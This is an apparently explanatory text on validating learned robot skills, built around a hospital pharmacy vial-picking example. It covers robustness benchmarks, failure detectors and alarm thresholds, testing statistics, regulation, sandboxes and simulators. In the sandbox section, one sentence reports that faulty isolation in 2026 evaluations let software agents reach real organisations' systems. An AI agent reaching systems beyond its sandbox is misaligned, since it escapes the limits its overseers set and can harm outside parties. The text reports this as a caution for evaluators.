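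The test in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* that most closely matches the patient's hand puts an obstacle in the robot's path. None of the five policies tested completed the task more than 20 per cent of the time with an obstacle. The researchers then trained π0.5 on ten runs for each of eight other tasks, with obstacles and several other changes. On the test tasks, its success with obstacles rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent. The policy generalised impressively from little data, but someone had to think of including obstacles in the training. Success with a shifted camera rose only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent. The score measures whether the robot reaches its goal, but a robot that meets a hand may need to abandon its goal temporarily.

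More frequent camera images did not reliably help when something changed during a run. Across five policies and five kinds of change, average success was 21.6 per cent when the robot completed each chunk of actions before taking a new image, 24.1 per cent when it took one halfway through, and 19.2 per cent when it took one after an eighth of the chunk. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time after its target moved and never when the researchers froze the camera image just before the move, so it did use the new images but hardly benefited from them.

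Several changes at once can reduce success much more than any one of them alone. π0.5 succeeded 70.0 per cent of the time under one change and 92.5 per cent under another. If the two acted independently, it would succeed about 65 per cent of the time under both, but it managed only 12.5 per cent. The other four policies scored between 9 and 13 per cent. These scores are close to one in eight, which a policy would get by always solving one of the eight tasks and never the others, so they may partly reflect how the researchers built the combined tasks. Fei and colleagues also found that changes made each other's effects worse for OpenVLA-OFT. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) also reports marked losses under combined changes, but its researchers had selected the combinations by a preliminary screening.

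A success rate can also hide a change in behaviour. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that disturbances altered the robot's movements even in runs that succeeded. In the pharmacy, glare might make the gripper pass much closer to the neighbouring vials on its way to the right one, and the run would still count as a success unless the gripper touched them.

### Why the network always outputs a movement

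A robot can grasp at empty air because its network is a fixed calculation that turns any image of the right size into motor commands, just as the formula for the area of a rectangle gives an answer for any two numbers. Every training example paired a situation with a movement, so the network never learned an output that means "this is unfamiliar".

Some VLAs choose among possible movements by probability, and it is tempting to read a high probability as a sign of competence. Suppose the network gives the movements "left", "right" and "down" the scores 4, 1 and 0. The usual formula divides e to the power of each score by the sum for all three, so the probability of "left" is

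e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.94

These probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the camera shows. The 94 per cent means only that "left" scored much higher than the other two options, and all three could still be bad choices.

Policies that build a movement from random noise have a similar limitation. They learn to produce movements like those in the demonstrations, so a movement can look smooth and purposeful to the pharmacist even when it has no basis.

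Developers can add a "stop and ask" output, but they have to train it with examples of situations in which the robot should stop. The output may work for glare and hands if the examples include them, but fail in a situation nobody thought of. Many researchers therefore leave the policy as it is and add a separate program to monitor it.

### What failure detectors measure

A failure detector calculates a score during the run that should rise when something is going wrong. Researchers have based this score on several quantities:

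- Novelty is the distance between the current situation and those in normal runs. One version of *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) calculates it from a description of the objects in the scene.
- Prediction error is the difference between what a model expected to happen next and what happened.
- Disagreement is the extent to which several policies trained for the same task propose different movements.
- A learned failure score comes from a second network, which developers train on successful and failed runs.

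A robot skill can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in one that looks familiar. For example, a new poster behind the cabinet may raise the novelty score even though the grasp would succeed, while the heavy vial may look completely familiar until it slips.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a detector that uses the VLA's internal activations to produce a single score for the likelihood of failure. The researchers tested it with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, in simulation and on real robots, on tasks that the detector had not seen in training. They report that it balanced accuracy and speed better than the other detectors they tried. This suggests that the activations contain signs of failure shared across tasks. However, the result only compares detectors, and the pharmacist would need to know how many failures this one catches at her cabinet.

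*SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE and focuses on detecting failures after a distribution shift, when the robot works in conditions that differ from those used to train the detector. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) applied failure detection to surgical robots and tested each task on a real robot with 20 successful runs and 10 failures of each type. Each false alarm therefore adds five percentage points to the measured false-alarm rate, so tests this small can compare detectors but give only a rough idea of how one would perform in daily use.

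An alarm's timing matters as much as its accuracy. The alarm that Ahmed and colleagues built from named features typically went off only after the failure had begun. That may be early enough to stop a slow drift towards the wrong shelf, but too late to save a vial that is already falling.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration is a common way to set the score that triggers the alarm, and it needs only successful runs. The engineer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the highest of these. If the next successful run is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks first and triggers a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. The surgical study set its thresholds in exactly this way.

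Using the peak score of each run matters because a detector checks the score many times during a run. With 500 independent checks, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 39 per cent of successful runs would set off the alarm.

SAFE and *Robot-WATCHDOG* use a threshold that varies during the run. Even in a normal run, the score may jump when the fingers touch the glass, and a fixed threshold high enough to allow that jump would be too lenient while the arm crosses open space. *Robot-WATCHDOG* omits a correction for small samples, so it treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

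The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is also an average over many possible sets of 19 runs, and the engineer has only one set. There is about a one in seven chance (0.9¹⁹) that none of its runs is among the most unusual 10 per cent, in which case the threshold will be too low and the false-alarm rate will be above 10 per cent.

The method does not control how many failures the detector misses. A detector that produced random numbers would also have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate after calibration, but it would catch only 5 per cent of failures.

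The calculation is valid only if the new run resembles the calibration runs, which it may not after a distribution shift. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings as reasons why the guarantee does not strictly hold in use. A brighter lamp could raise the score in every run and set off the alarm constantly, or it could hide the signs of failure that the detector relies on.

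The hospital could calibrate the detector at its own cabinet and recalibrate it after every lamp change. It would have to choose the calibration runs carefully. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that if the robot damages a box during one of these runs, the detector will treat such damage as normal. The supplier's demonstrations are not a good substitute, because the policy's own runs drift into situations the demonstrator never encountered.

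### When most alarms are false

Suppose the vial skill fails in 1 per cent of runs, and the detector catches 95 per cent of failures and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs. This sounds like a good detector. In 10,000 runs, the result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Run succeeds | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

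Only about 16 per cent of the alarms (95 of 590) are real. Successful runs are so much more common than failures that false alarms on even a small share of them outnumber the real alarms. At 200 vials a day, the pharmacist would get about 12 alarms a day, two of them real, and the detector would miss a failure roughly every ten days.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are real to 66 per cent, if the detector still caught as many failures. It would probably catch fewer, because the alarm threshold would have to be higher. The simple calibration method would also need at least 199 successful runs instead of 19.

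The share of alarms that are real depends on the skill's failure rate, which can change quickly. If a new brand of vial raises that rate to 20 per cent and the detector works as well as before, 83 per cent of alarms are real. A sudden cluster of alarms therefore deserves more attention than a single alarm, although it may also mean that the new vials have disrupted the detector rather than the skill.

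Whether the robot should stop at every alarm depends on how bad a failure is compared with a stop. With 590 alarms for 95 real failures, the robot stops about six times for each failure caught. If stopping always prevents the harm when the alarm is real, it is worthwhile as long as a failure is more than about six times as bad as a stop. In the pharmacy, a stop might take two minutes of the pharmacist's time, so the false alarms would take up about 20 minutes of her day. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend to avoid a wrong drug or a broken vial of a chemotherapy drug. But she may get used to false alarms and begin to dismiss them without looking.

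In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, pausing after a change during the run raised the average success rates of four policies by 19 to 28 percentage points but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16. The hospital would therefore have to test whether pausing helps its own skill.

The same detector would be much harder to use on a surgical robot that is holding a bleeding vessel closed. If an alarm makes the robot let go, about five out of six alarms will injure a patient whose operation was going well. A higher threshold would reduce these injuries but miss more real failures, so the surgical team needs a response that is safe even when the alarm is false.

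## What test runs before activation can show

Before the pharmacist lets the vial skill handle real orders, the hospital can run it at its own cabinet and count the failures. These runs are stronger evidence if there are many of them and the robot doesn't change afterwards.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the robot picks 300 vials without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the probability of such a clean series would be

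0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The engineer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. In general, n independent runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n:

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at two minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 per cent | 30 | 1 hour |
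| Below 1 per cent | 300 | 10 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |

If one run in the series fails, the engineer needs about 475 runs instead of 300 to support a failure rate "below 1 per cent". She can't discard the failed run and start counting again, because a skill that gets enough attempts will eventually produce a series without failures by luck.

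Suppliers can make this mistake without noticing. If a supplier trains 14 versions of a skill, each with a failure rate of 1 per cent, there is about an even chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a failure. The hospital then receives that version with its perfect record and is not told about the other 13.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for some time without failing, she should give it only a 50 per cent chance of running for as long again without failing. After 300 clean picks, the pharmacist should therefore give even odds of a failure within the next 300, which is a day and a half of work at 200 vials a day.

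### What the calculation assumes

The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent, that the test conditions match those in use, and that the system does not change.

Runs are not independent if they repeat the same situation. Suppose the engineer tests 30 different vials ten times each, and the skill always does the same thing with the same vial. If all 300 runs succeed, she still has only 30 independent results, which support a failure rate below 10 per cent rather than below 1 per cent.

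Test conditions can differ from use in ways that more runs won't correct. If the engineer tests only in the morning, 30,000 clean runs don't show how the skill will handle afternoon glare on the cabinet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

Installing a skill breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. The pharmacy robot may have picked 200 boxes a day for a year without a failure, which would support a failure rate below about 1 in 24,000. But it did so without the vial skill. Installing that skill gives the planner another option and the graphics processor another job, and it may change the box skill itself if both skills use one network. The engineer can keep part of the old evidence if she can show from the robot's design, since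 the old test runs can't show it, that the box skill shares none of these components with the new one.

Every later update raises the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that is repaired after a failure and run again. A bad repair can make the program worse by any amount, so its earlier successes give no upper limit on how often it will fail after the repair. Only another long period without failures can restore confidence. The 1,000 hours of testing for "below 1 in 10,000" take six weeks without a break. If the supplier retrains the vial skill every month, each version will be replaced before its test finishes.

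### Very low failure rates

The more often a robot does a task, the lower its failure rate should be. A fleet of 100 pharmacy robots that each pick 200 vials a day makes 7.3 million picks a year. To support the claim that the fleet will average less than one dangerous failure a year, the engineers would need about 22 million clean runs, or 83 years of testing on one robot.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would have to run an aircraft system to see it fail. They assumed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about ten billion hours. A single copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the average wait would still be 114 years.

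Software should improve during testing as engineers repair the faults they find. Reliability growth models use the time between successive failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as its developers removed six bugs. According to the model, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

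Testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054, while the amount of testing increased almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large programs in which about a third of the faults each appeared only once in every 5,000 years of running.

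Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make few decisions and that engineers can test much faster than they run in use:

expected test time = time per test × decisions per mission ÷ permitted failure probability

If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that makes ten decisions per second needs more than a million years of testing to meet the aircraft requirement, while one that makes a single decision a month needs 16 days. A real robot arm can't be tested that quickly, because a two-minute pick also takes two minutes in a test. A simulator can run faster, but its results are useful only if it resembles reality closely enough.

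Faster computers have made long simulated tests practical since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that after a billion simulated runs, the engineer has to ask whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that scores each run can recognise a failure, rather than whether there were enough runs.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, so they reject the fixed figures that others have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

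For learned skills, these limits usually matter only once failures have become so rare that the hospital stops seeing them. Many policies in published robot tests fail in several per cent of runs even under familiar conditions, and a few hundred trials are enough to show that.

### Tests aimed at likely failures

The 3/n rule treats all runs alike, but an engineer can save a great deal of testing if she knows where failures are likely. Suppose 1 per cent of the hospital's vials are brown, and the skill can fail only with those. If it picks 300 brown vials without a failure, it fails with less than 1 per cent of them, so its overall failure rate is below

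0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. With vials taken at random, she would have needed 30,000 runs to reach the same conclusion, because only 300 of them would have been brown.

The saving depends on the assumption that clear vials are safe. Mechanical engineers can often make this kind of assumption because they know what puts a part under stress. A bridge that carries twice the permitted load will normally carry the permitted load too. Littlewood and Strigini object that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than an excess of one identifiable stress. They accept stress tests as a way to find faults but not as a measure of reliability.

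A robot skill is partly mechanical, so the objection applies to only some of its failures. A gripper that holds a 200-gram vial will very probably hold a 100-gram vial of the same shape and material. But if the network recognises a vial under harsh glare, it may still fail under slight glare from another direction. Stress tests can therefore provide better evidence of the gripper's strength than of the network's ability to recognise objects.

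### Adding evidence from the design

Engineers also know how a system was built, and Littlewood and Strigini examine how much this adds. Suppose a development team has used the same method for ten earlier programs, and all ten met their requirements. If the engineer had no opinion about the method beforehand, the expected probability that the next program will also meet them is

(10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) ≈ 0.92

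This assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

A perfect record of ten projects thus justifies roughly 90 per cent confidence that the eleventh program is correct. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini recommend treating such evidence as a probability that the program has no faults at all. It can then be combined with test results. Suppose the pharmacy has a short program that prevents the planner from using the vial skill for cardboard boxes. The engineer is 90 per cent sure that it is correct, and it passes 300 tests. If a faulty version would fail once in 300 runs, it would have a 37 per cent chance of passing them all. The probability that the program is faulty is now

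(0.10 × 0.37) ÷ (0.10 × 0.37 + 0.90) ≈ 0.04

and the probability that it fails in the next run is a three-hundredth of this, or about 1 in 7,600. No other assumption about how often a faulty version fails gives a noticeably worse result. Without the design evidence, the same formula as for the ten projects would have given 1 in 302.

In this example, the combination is about 25 times better than testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini also expected some improvement, but far too little to meet the aircraft requirement. The initial 90 per cent is also open to dispute. Strigini (2025) remarks in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident rates are "so often wrong".

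This method is of almost no use for the vial network itself. The network's supplier reports that it fails in 5 per cent of attempts, so the probability that it has no faults is zero. Evidence from the design can help much more with the readable programs around a learned skill, such as the one that restricts the planner, than with the skill itself.

The hospital can also arrange the task so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. Suppose the vial skill picks the wrong vial once in 1,000 attempts, and the label scanner misses one wrong vial in 1,000. If these errors are independent, a wrong vial gets past both once in a million picks. Testing each part to the required level takes 3,000 error-free runs, while testing the combination directly would take three million. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than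 they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for all of them. In the pharmacy, a smudged label could cause errors in both the vial skill and the scanner.

### Comparing an old and a new version

When the supplier offers an improved vial skill, the hospital needs to know whether it is better than its current one. Small tests often give the wrong answer. Suppose both versions succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the engineer tries each ten times. In about four out of ten such comparisons, one version will appear at least 20 percentage points better than the other. To detect an improvement from 80 to 85 per cent, she would need about 900 runs of each version.

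She can often manage with fewer runs if both versions start from the same states. Some arrangements of vials are easy and others are hard, and if one version happens to get more of the easy ones, it looks better than it is. With paired runs, both versions face each arrangement once. The result might look like this:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 79 | 1 |
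| Old version fails | 9 | 11 |

The old version succeeded 80 times and the new one 88 times. The 90 arrangements in which both did equally well do not help to decide which is better, so the engineer looks only at the other ten. If the versions were equally good, each of these ten would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one is then

2 × (1 + 10) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

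so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the versions had started from different arrangements, luck would have produced a difference as large as 80 against 88 more than one time in ten. The engineer should also look closely at the one arrangement that only the old version could handle. If the new version dropped a chemotherapy drug there, the better average may not be worth it.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) LBM Team developed a careful version of this procedure for real robots and used it to compare policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. Each policy ran once from each starting arrangement, in random order, and the operator did not know which policy was running. Between runs, the operator put the objects back in place by matching the live camera picture to a stored image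 of the scene. The team made 50 real runs, or usually 200 simulated ones, for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

Scoring also needs checking. Other staff members rescored about 27 per cent of the real runs and disagreed with 2.3 per cent of the original judgements of success or failure. Errors at this rate hardly affect a comparison between 60 and 80 per cent, but they can hide the difference between failure rates of 1 and 2 per cent. A hospital that wants to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent would need a second check on each pick, such as scanning the label and weighing the vial.

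The TRI team found that pretrained policies fine-tuned on a particular task outperformed single-task policies when it combined the results from all tasks. But on the 16 simulated tasks included in pretraining, it found a clear advantage on only three under familiar conditions, compared with ten after changes in lighting, cameras and textures. A test at one well-lit cabinet may therefore show no difference between two versions that would perform quite differently under another lamp.

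On one of these tasks, turning a cup upside down, the further-trained policy did much worse. In 89 of 200 runs under familiar conditions, the robot did not move from its starting position, but this did not happen under the changed conditions. The policy's good average gave no sign of this failure.

The team aimed for tasks on which the policies would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. The resulting success rates are useful for ranking policies but do not estimate how often a robot would fail in ordinary work. The statistical results apply only to the networks the team tested, not to retrained versions. The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they use too few runs.

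### Stopping a comparison early

Robot tests are slow, so engineers like to stop as soon as the result seems clear. This is a mistake with an ordinary statistical test, because checking after every run gives them many chances to mistake a lucky streak for a real result. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparisons of robot policies are often limited to 10 to 60 trials. It proposes a method, N-SCORE, that allows engineers to check after every pair of runs.

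It works like a bet. The engineer starts with one euro and repeatedly bets part of her money that the new version will do better than the old one. After each pair of runs, she multiplies her money by

1 + stake × (score of the new version − score of the old version)

where the stake is a fraction between 0 and 1 that she sets from earlier results, and the scores also lie between 0 and 1. If the new version is no better, the bet is not in her favour, and her chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. If she does reach 20 euros, she can stop and conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the new version is better. With a constant stake of one half, eight pairs in which only the new version succeeds are enough if the old version never wins, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

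The scores can include partial credit, so a robot that grasps the vial but places it badly scores higher than one that never moves. In data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated runs, N-SCORE needed up to 70 per cent fewer runs than tests with a fixed number of runs. *AnyRank* (2026) uses sequential testing to rank policies.

The guarantee limits how often the engineer adopts a version that is no better than the old one, but in a critical task the hospital is more worried about adopting one that is worse. She can reverse the bet and look for evidence that the old version is better, but finding none may only mean that she stopped too soon. Rare failures are especially hard to compare. An ordinary fixed-size test would need more than 23,000 runs of each version to detect that dangerous failures have doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

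Partial credit can also hide harm. A robot that completes 90 per cent of the task and then drops the vial scores higher than one that never moves, but may do more damage. The engineer should therefore count broken and wrongly picked vials separately.

### Which old combinations to retest

A new version of one skill can affect every sequence that contains it. Regression test selection is a standard way for software engineers to avoid repeating all their tests after a change. They trace which parts of a program depend on the changed part and repeat only the tests that use those parts.

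Qin and colleagues tried using tools to select tests for the peg-insertion modules from their swap study, but this did not help. A tool that checked for code changes selected no tests, because the modules differed only in their weights. A tool that checked for changed weight files selected every test, because retraining changes the whole file.

They proposed a rule called the Hybrid Selector, which uses each module's success rate when it controls the robot alone. For each update, it works as follows:

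1. Compare the success rates of the old and new modules when each runs alone.
2. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, decide without testing the sequence. Accept the new module if it has the higher rate, and reject it if it has the lower one.
3. If they differ by less than 10 points, run the whole sequence with the new module. Accept the module if the sequence's success rate is at most 5 points lower than before, and otherwise reject it.

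When set A received D's reach module, for example, the module's success rate when tested alone rose from 5 to 88 per cent, so the selector accepted it without further tests. When set A received B's reach module, this rate fell only from 5 to 3 per cent, so the selector tested the sequence. The sequence's success rate fell from 16 to 13 per cent, but the selector still accepted the module because the drop was within the tolerance.

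Qin and colleagues evaluated the selector on 48 simulated updates. As a reference, they labelled an update good only if it raised the sequence's success rate over 100 paired runs, and counted ties as regressions. By this standard, half of the updates were good. The table shows how often each method agreed with the reference label, and how many of the 24 regressions it missed:

| Method | Agreement (per cent) | Regressions missed | Updates that needed a sequence test |
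|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 50.0 | 24 | 0 |
| Compare the modules alone | 75.0 | 11 | 0 |
| Hybrid Selector | 81.25 | 9 | 24 |
| Retest every sequence | 75.0 | 12 | 48 |

Retesting everything did worse than testing half as much because it accepted any sequence that lost less than 5 points, while the reference label, which came from the same runs, counted every loss as a regression. All 12 errors from full retesting were ties or losses of less than 5 points. The selector avoided three of them because it had already rejected those modules for doing much worse alone.

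With only 30 runs per test, full retesting did better than the selector, agreeing with the label in 85.4 per cent of cases compared with 75.0 per cent. The selector's lead at 100 runs consists of three updates, which is too few to rule out chance. It did better than most random choices of 24 sequences to test. Random choices agreed with the label 75.1 per cent of the time on average and did as well as the selector in about 4 per cent of trials.

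The stated saving also leaves out the runs needed to test each module alone, which Qin and colleagues do not count because each result can be reused in many decisions. Testing 16 modules 100 times each adds 1,600 runs to the 2,400 for the 24 sequences, for a total of 4,000. Full retesting took 4,800, so in this experiment the selector needed about 83 per cent as many runs, rather than half.

This is weak support for using the selector in critical tasks. The selector missed 9 of 24 regressions, and the comparison comes from one research group and one simulated task. The modules were probably all trained on the whole task, which made the success rate of a module tested alone unusually informative. The selector also weights all failures equally. A 4-point drop in success rate is acceptable if the robot sometimes needs a second attempt to pick up a box, but not if it breaks 4 more vials in every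 100.

The hospital could use such a rule only for sequences in which a failure does little harm. It should retest every sequence that involves a dangerous drug, even if the new module seems to work well on its own. It should set the tolerance for each type of harm before it sees the results. It should also retest skills that only share a processor, camera or network with the new one, because neither the selector nor a list of sequences would include them.

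### Whether the earlier approval still applies

Even a well-tested skill can leave the hospital with a robot that differs from the one its manufacturer assessed. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with such cases under the term "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial only if it meets all these conditions:

- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
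- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The definition includes software, but many new skills will not meet it. The vial skill creates a new hazard, since the robot can now break a vial of a chemotherapy drug. If the hospital responds by installing a light barrier that stops the arm and connecting it to the robot's safety controller, the modification is probably substantial. If it only gives the pharmacist gloves and a spill kit, the modification probably isn't, although the vial is just as likely to break.

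It is also unclear what a manufacturer has foreseen. A company that runs a skill store expects its customers to install skills, but it may not have expected this particular skill to handle toxic drugs. The more precisely its risk assessment describes the permitted skills, the easier it is to tell whether the assessment covers a new one.

The regulation has stricter rules for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" and requires an outside body to assess them. The vial skill is not a safety function, but a learned person detector that stops the arm would be. Lawyers can still dispute whether a network is self-evolving if its weights stay fixed between updates.

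The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of a surgical robot could commit to retrain an instrument tracker on new images and release the updated version only if it passes specified tests.

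Such a plan suits regular updates of a known skill better than a store full of new ones. It has to describe the changes beforehand, and the device must keep its intended use. A robot approved for holding a camera could not learn to cut tissue under such a plan. The plan also covers only the manufacturer's own changes, so a hospital that installs another company's skill can't rely on it.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the surrounding cell. An arm can therefore comply with Part 1 while its application is unsafe. A new skill can change the application without changing any mechanical part, so whoever is responsible for the application should repeat the risk assessment. Because the standard is written for industry,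 a hospital robot may need to meet other standards as well.

### Who has to test

In the pharmacy, one company made the robot, another trained the vial skill, and the hospital owns the cabinet. Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery, including the risk assessment and the technical documentation. That would be the hospital if its technician installs the skill and connects the light barrier, or normally a specialist company if the hospital hires one to do the work. Private users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

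If the modification is not substantial, the robot's maker remains responsible for the machine it sold, but not automatically for what another company's skill does with it. EU law requires the hospital, as an employer, to give staff work equipment that they can use safely. The skill's author may have few duties under the Machinery Regulation, which treats software sold separately as a safety component only if it performs a safety function. The hospital's contract with the author therefore matters a good deal.

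The skill's author knows the training data and is therefore best able to measure the range of positions and lighting in which the skill works. The robot's maker is best able to check that the safety functions still respond in time while the new network is running. Only the hospital, or a company working on its premises, can test the whole sequence with the hospital's own cabinet, vials and trays.

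The contract should require the author to report the number of runs and failures for both the exact weights it delivers and the versions it rejected. It should also forbid automatic updates. Otherwise the author might replace the network overnight, and the robot would start work with a combination that nobody had tested.

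## Sandboxes, shadow running and staged activation

Testing the vial skill at the real cabinet is slow, and every run risks a vial. The hospital can find many faults faster in a sandbox, where the skill's actions can't do real harm. It can then run the skill alongside the real work without letting it control anything, and finally give it a few orders at a time to carry out.

### Kinds of sandbox

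Engineers use "sandbox" to mean a restricted computer, a simulated world or a fenced cell containing a real robot. On a restricted computer, a program can reach only the files, networks and devices that the engineer allows. She can run the vial skill there on recorded camera images, with no arm attached. This shows whether the program crashes, tries to contact a server, requests control of the wheels or runs more slowly than the supplier claimed. It does not show whether the skill can pick up a vial, because the recorded images don't change in response to its commands. The restrictions can also fail. In several AI evaluations in 2026, faulty isolation let software agents reach real organisations' systems.

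A simulated world responds to each command. The skill can break ten thousand simulated vials overnight, and the engineer can run driving, picking and placing in sequence or put a simulated hand in front of the shelf without risking injury. But a simulator includes only what someone has modelled, so if condensation on refrigerated vials was left out, the simulation will not show vials slipping because of it.

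The real arm works in a fenced cell at a copy of the cabinet, using vials of dyed water so that leaks are easy to see. Friction, reflections in the glass, worn gripper pads and motor delays are real. But testing there is slow, and it doesn't reproduce a busy pharmacist reaching past the robot.

A wrong action scale is a fault that only the cell may reveal. Suppose the hospital's robot uses twice the scale that the skill's network needs. The network outputs the correct numbers on the restricted computer, and these numbers move the arm correctly in a simulator that the supplier set up with the correct scale. In the cell, the hospital's own motion controller converts them, and the arm lunges at the cabinet. The restricted computer is better for finding other faults, such as a skill secretly sending camera images to its supplier, which may not affect how the arm moves in the cell.

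### How well simulators predict real success

It is easier for a simulator to show which of two skills is better than to show how often either will fail. In this invented example, two simulators predict the success rates, in per cent, of three skills:

| Skill | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 65 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 94 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 81 |

Simulator X ranks the skills correctly, and its predicted failure rates correlate perfectly with the real ones. But it predicts that skill A will fail in 35 per cent of attempts, seven times the true rate. Simulator Y's predictions are all within five percentage points of the true rates, but a buyer who relied on them would wrongly choose skill B over skill A.

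SIMPLER, a 2024 set of simulated copies of real robot test scenes, ranked policies well. It puts photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and its simulated arm was adjusted until it followed commands much as the real one did. Across the several policies tested, simulated success rates correlated strongly with real ones.

They also used a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they found the other policies that the simulator had ranked in the wrong order relative to it, took the largest real difference in success rate among these pairs, and averaged the results across policies. Simulator Y swaps A and B, whose real success rates differ by 5 points, so its score is (5 + 5 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 points. Simulator X scores zero. The measure penalises a simulator for ranking a much worse policy above a better one, but not for getting every failure rate wrong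 if the order is correct.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used a video model, Veo, instead of a hand-built simulator to test its robot policies. The policy receives an image and proposes a movement, the video model generates the images that should follow, and the policy reacts to those. The team can edit the first image to add an unfamiliar object or background, which takes much less work than modelling one. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real runs of eight versions of its policies on five two-armed tasks. It reported that the system could predict the versions' relative performance, including in unfamiliar scenes, and could expose unsafe behaviour. However, the company was testing its own policies with its own model, and a hospital cannot work out from relative performance how many vials a skill will break.

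A video model has no explicit rule that glass has weight. If a gripper that closes on an object nearly always lifts it in the training videos, the model may show the gripper lifting a vial that would slip in reality.

A simulator can predict the correct average failure rate and still mislead engineers about the cause. Suppose the vial skill fails 5 per cent of the time both in the simulator and in reality, but the simulated failures come from dim light and the real ones from brown glass. An engineer who relies on the simulator will improve the lighting, which won't prevent the real failures.

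Engineers can use some real runs to correct the success rate measured in a simulator. Suppose the vial skill succeeds in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. An engineer recreates 50 of the simulated situations at the real cabinet. The skill succeeds in 42 of them, compared with 46 in the simulator. She subtracts this difference of 8 percentage points from the 90 per cent and estimates a real success rate of 82 per cent. SureSim, a method from 2025, uses this idea and also calculates the margin of error.

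The simulator reduces the number of real runs needed only if it predicts individual outcomes accurately. The 50 real runs alone give a margin of error of 10 points. If the simulator disagrees with them only on the four extra failures at the cabinet, the margin falls to about 8 points. If it wrongly predicts six successes and two failures, the estimate is still 82 per cent, but the margin rises to 11 points, so the simulator provides no benefit.

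### Shadow running

In shadow running, the host sends live sensor data to a new skill and records what the skill would do, while the old skill keeps control. If the supplier offers a second version of the vial skill, the first version can keep filling orders while the second receives the same camera images. The first vial skill has no older version to keep control, so the robot could point its camera at the cabinet and record which vial the skill would reach for, while the pharmacist takes the right one by hand.

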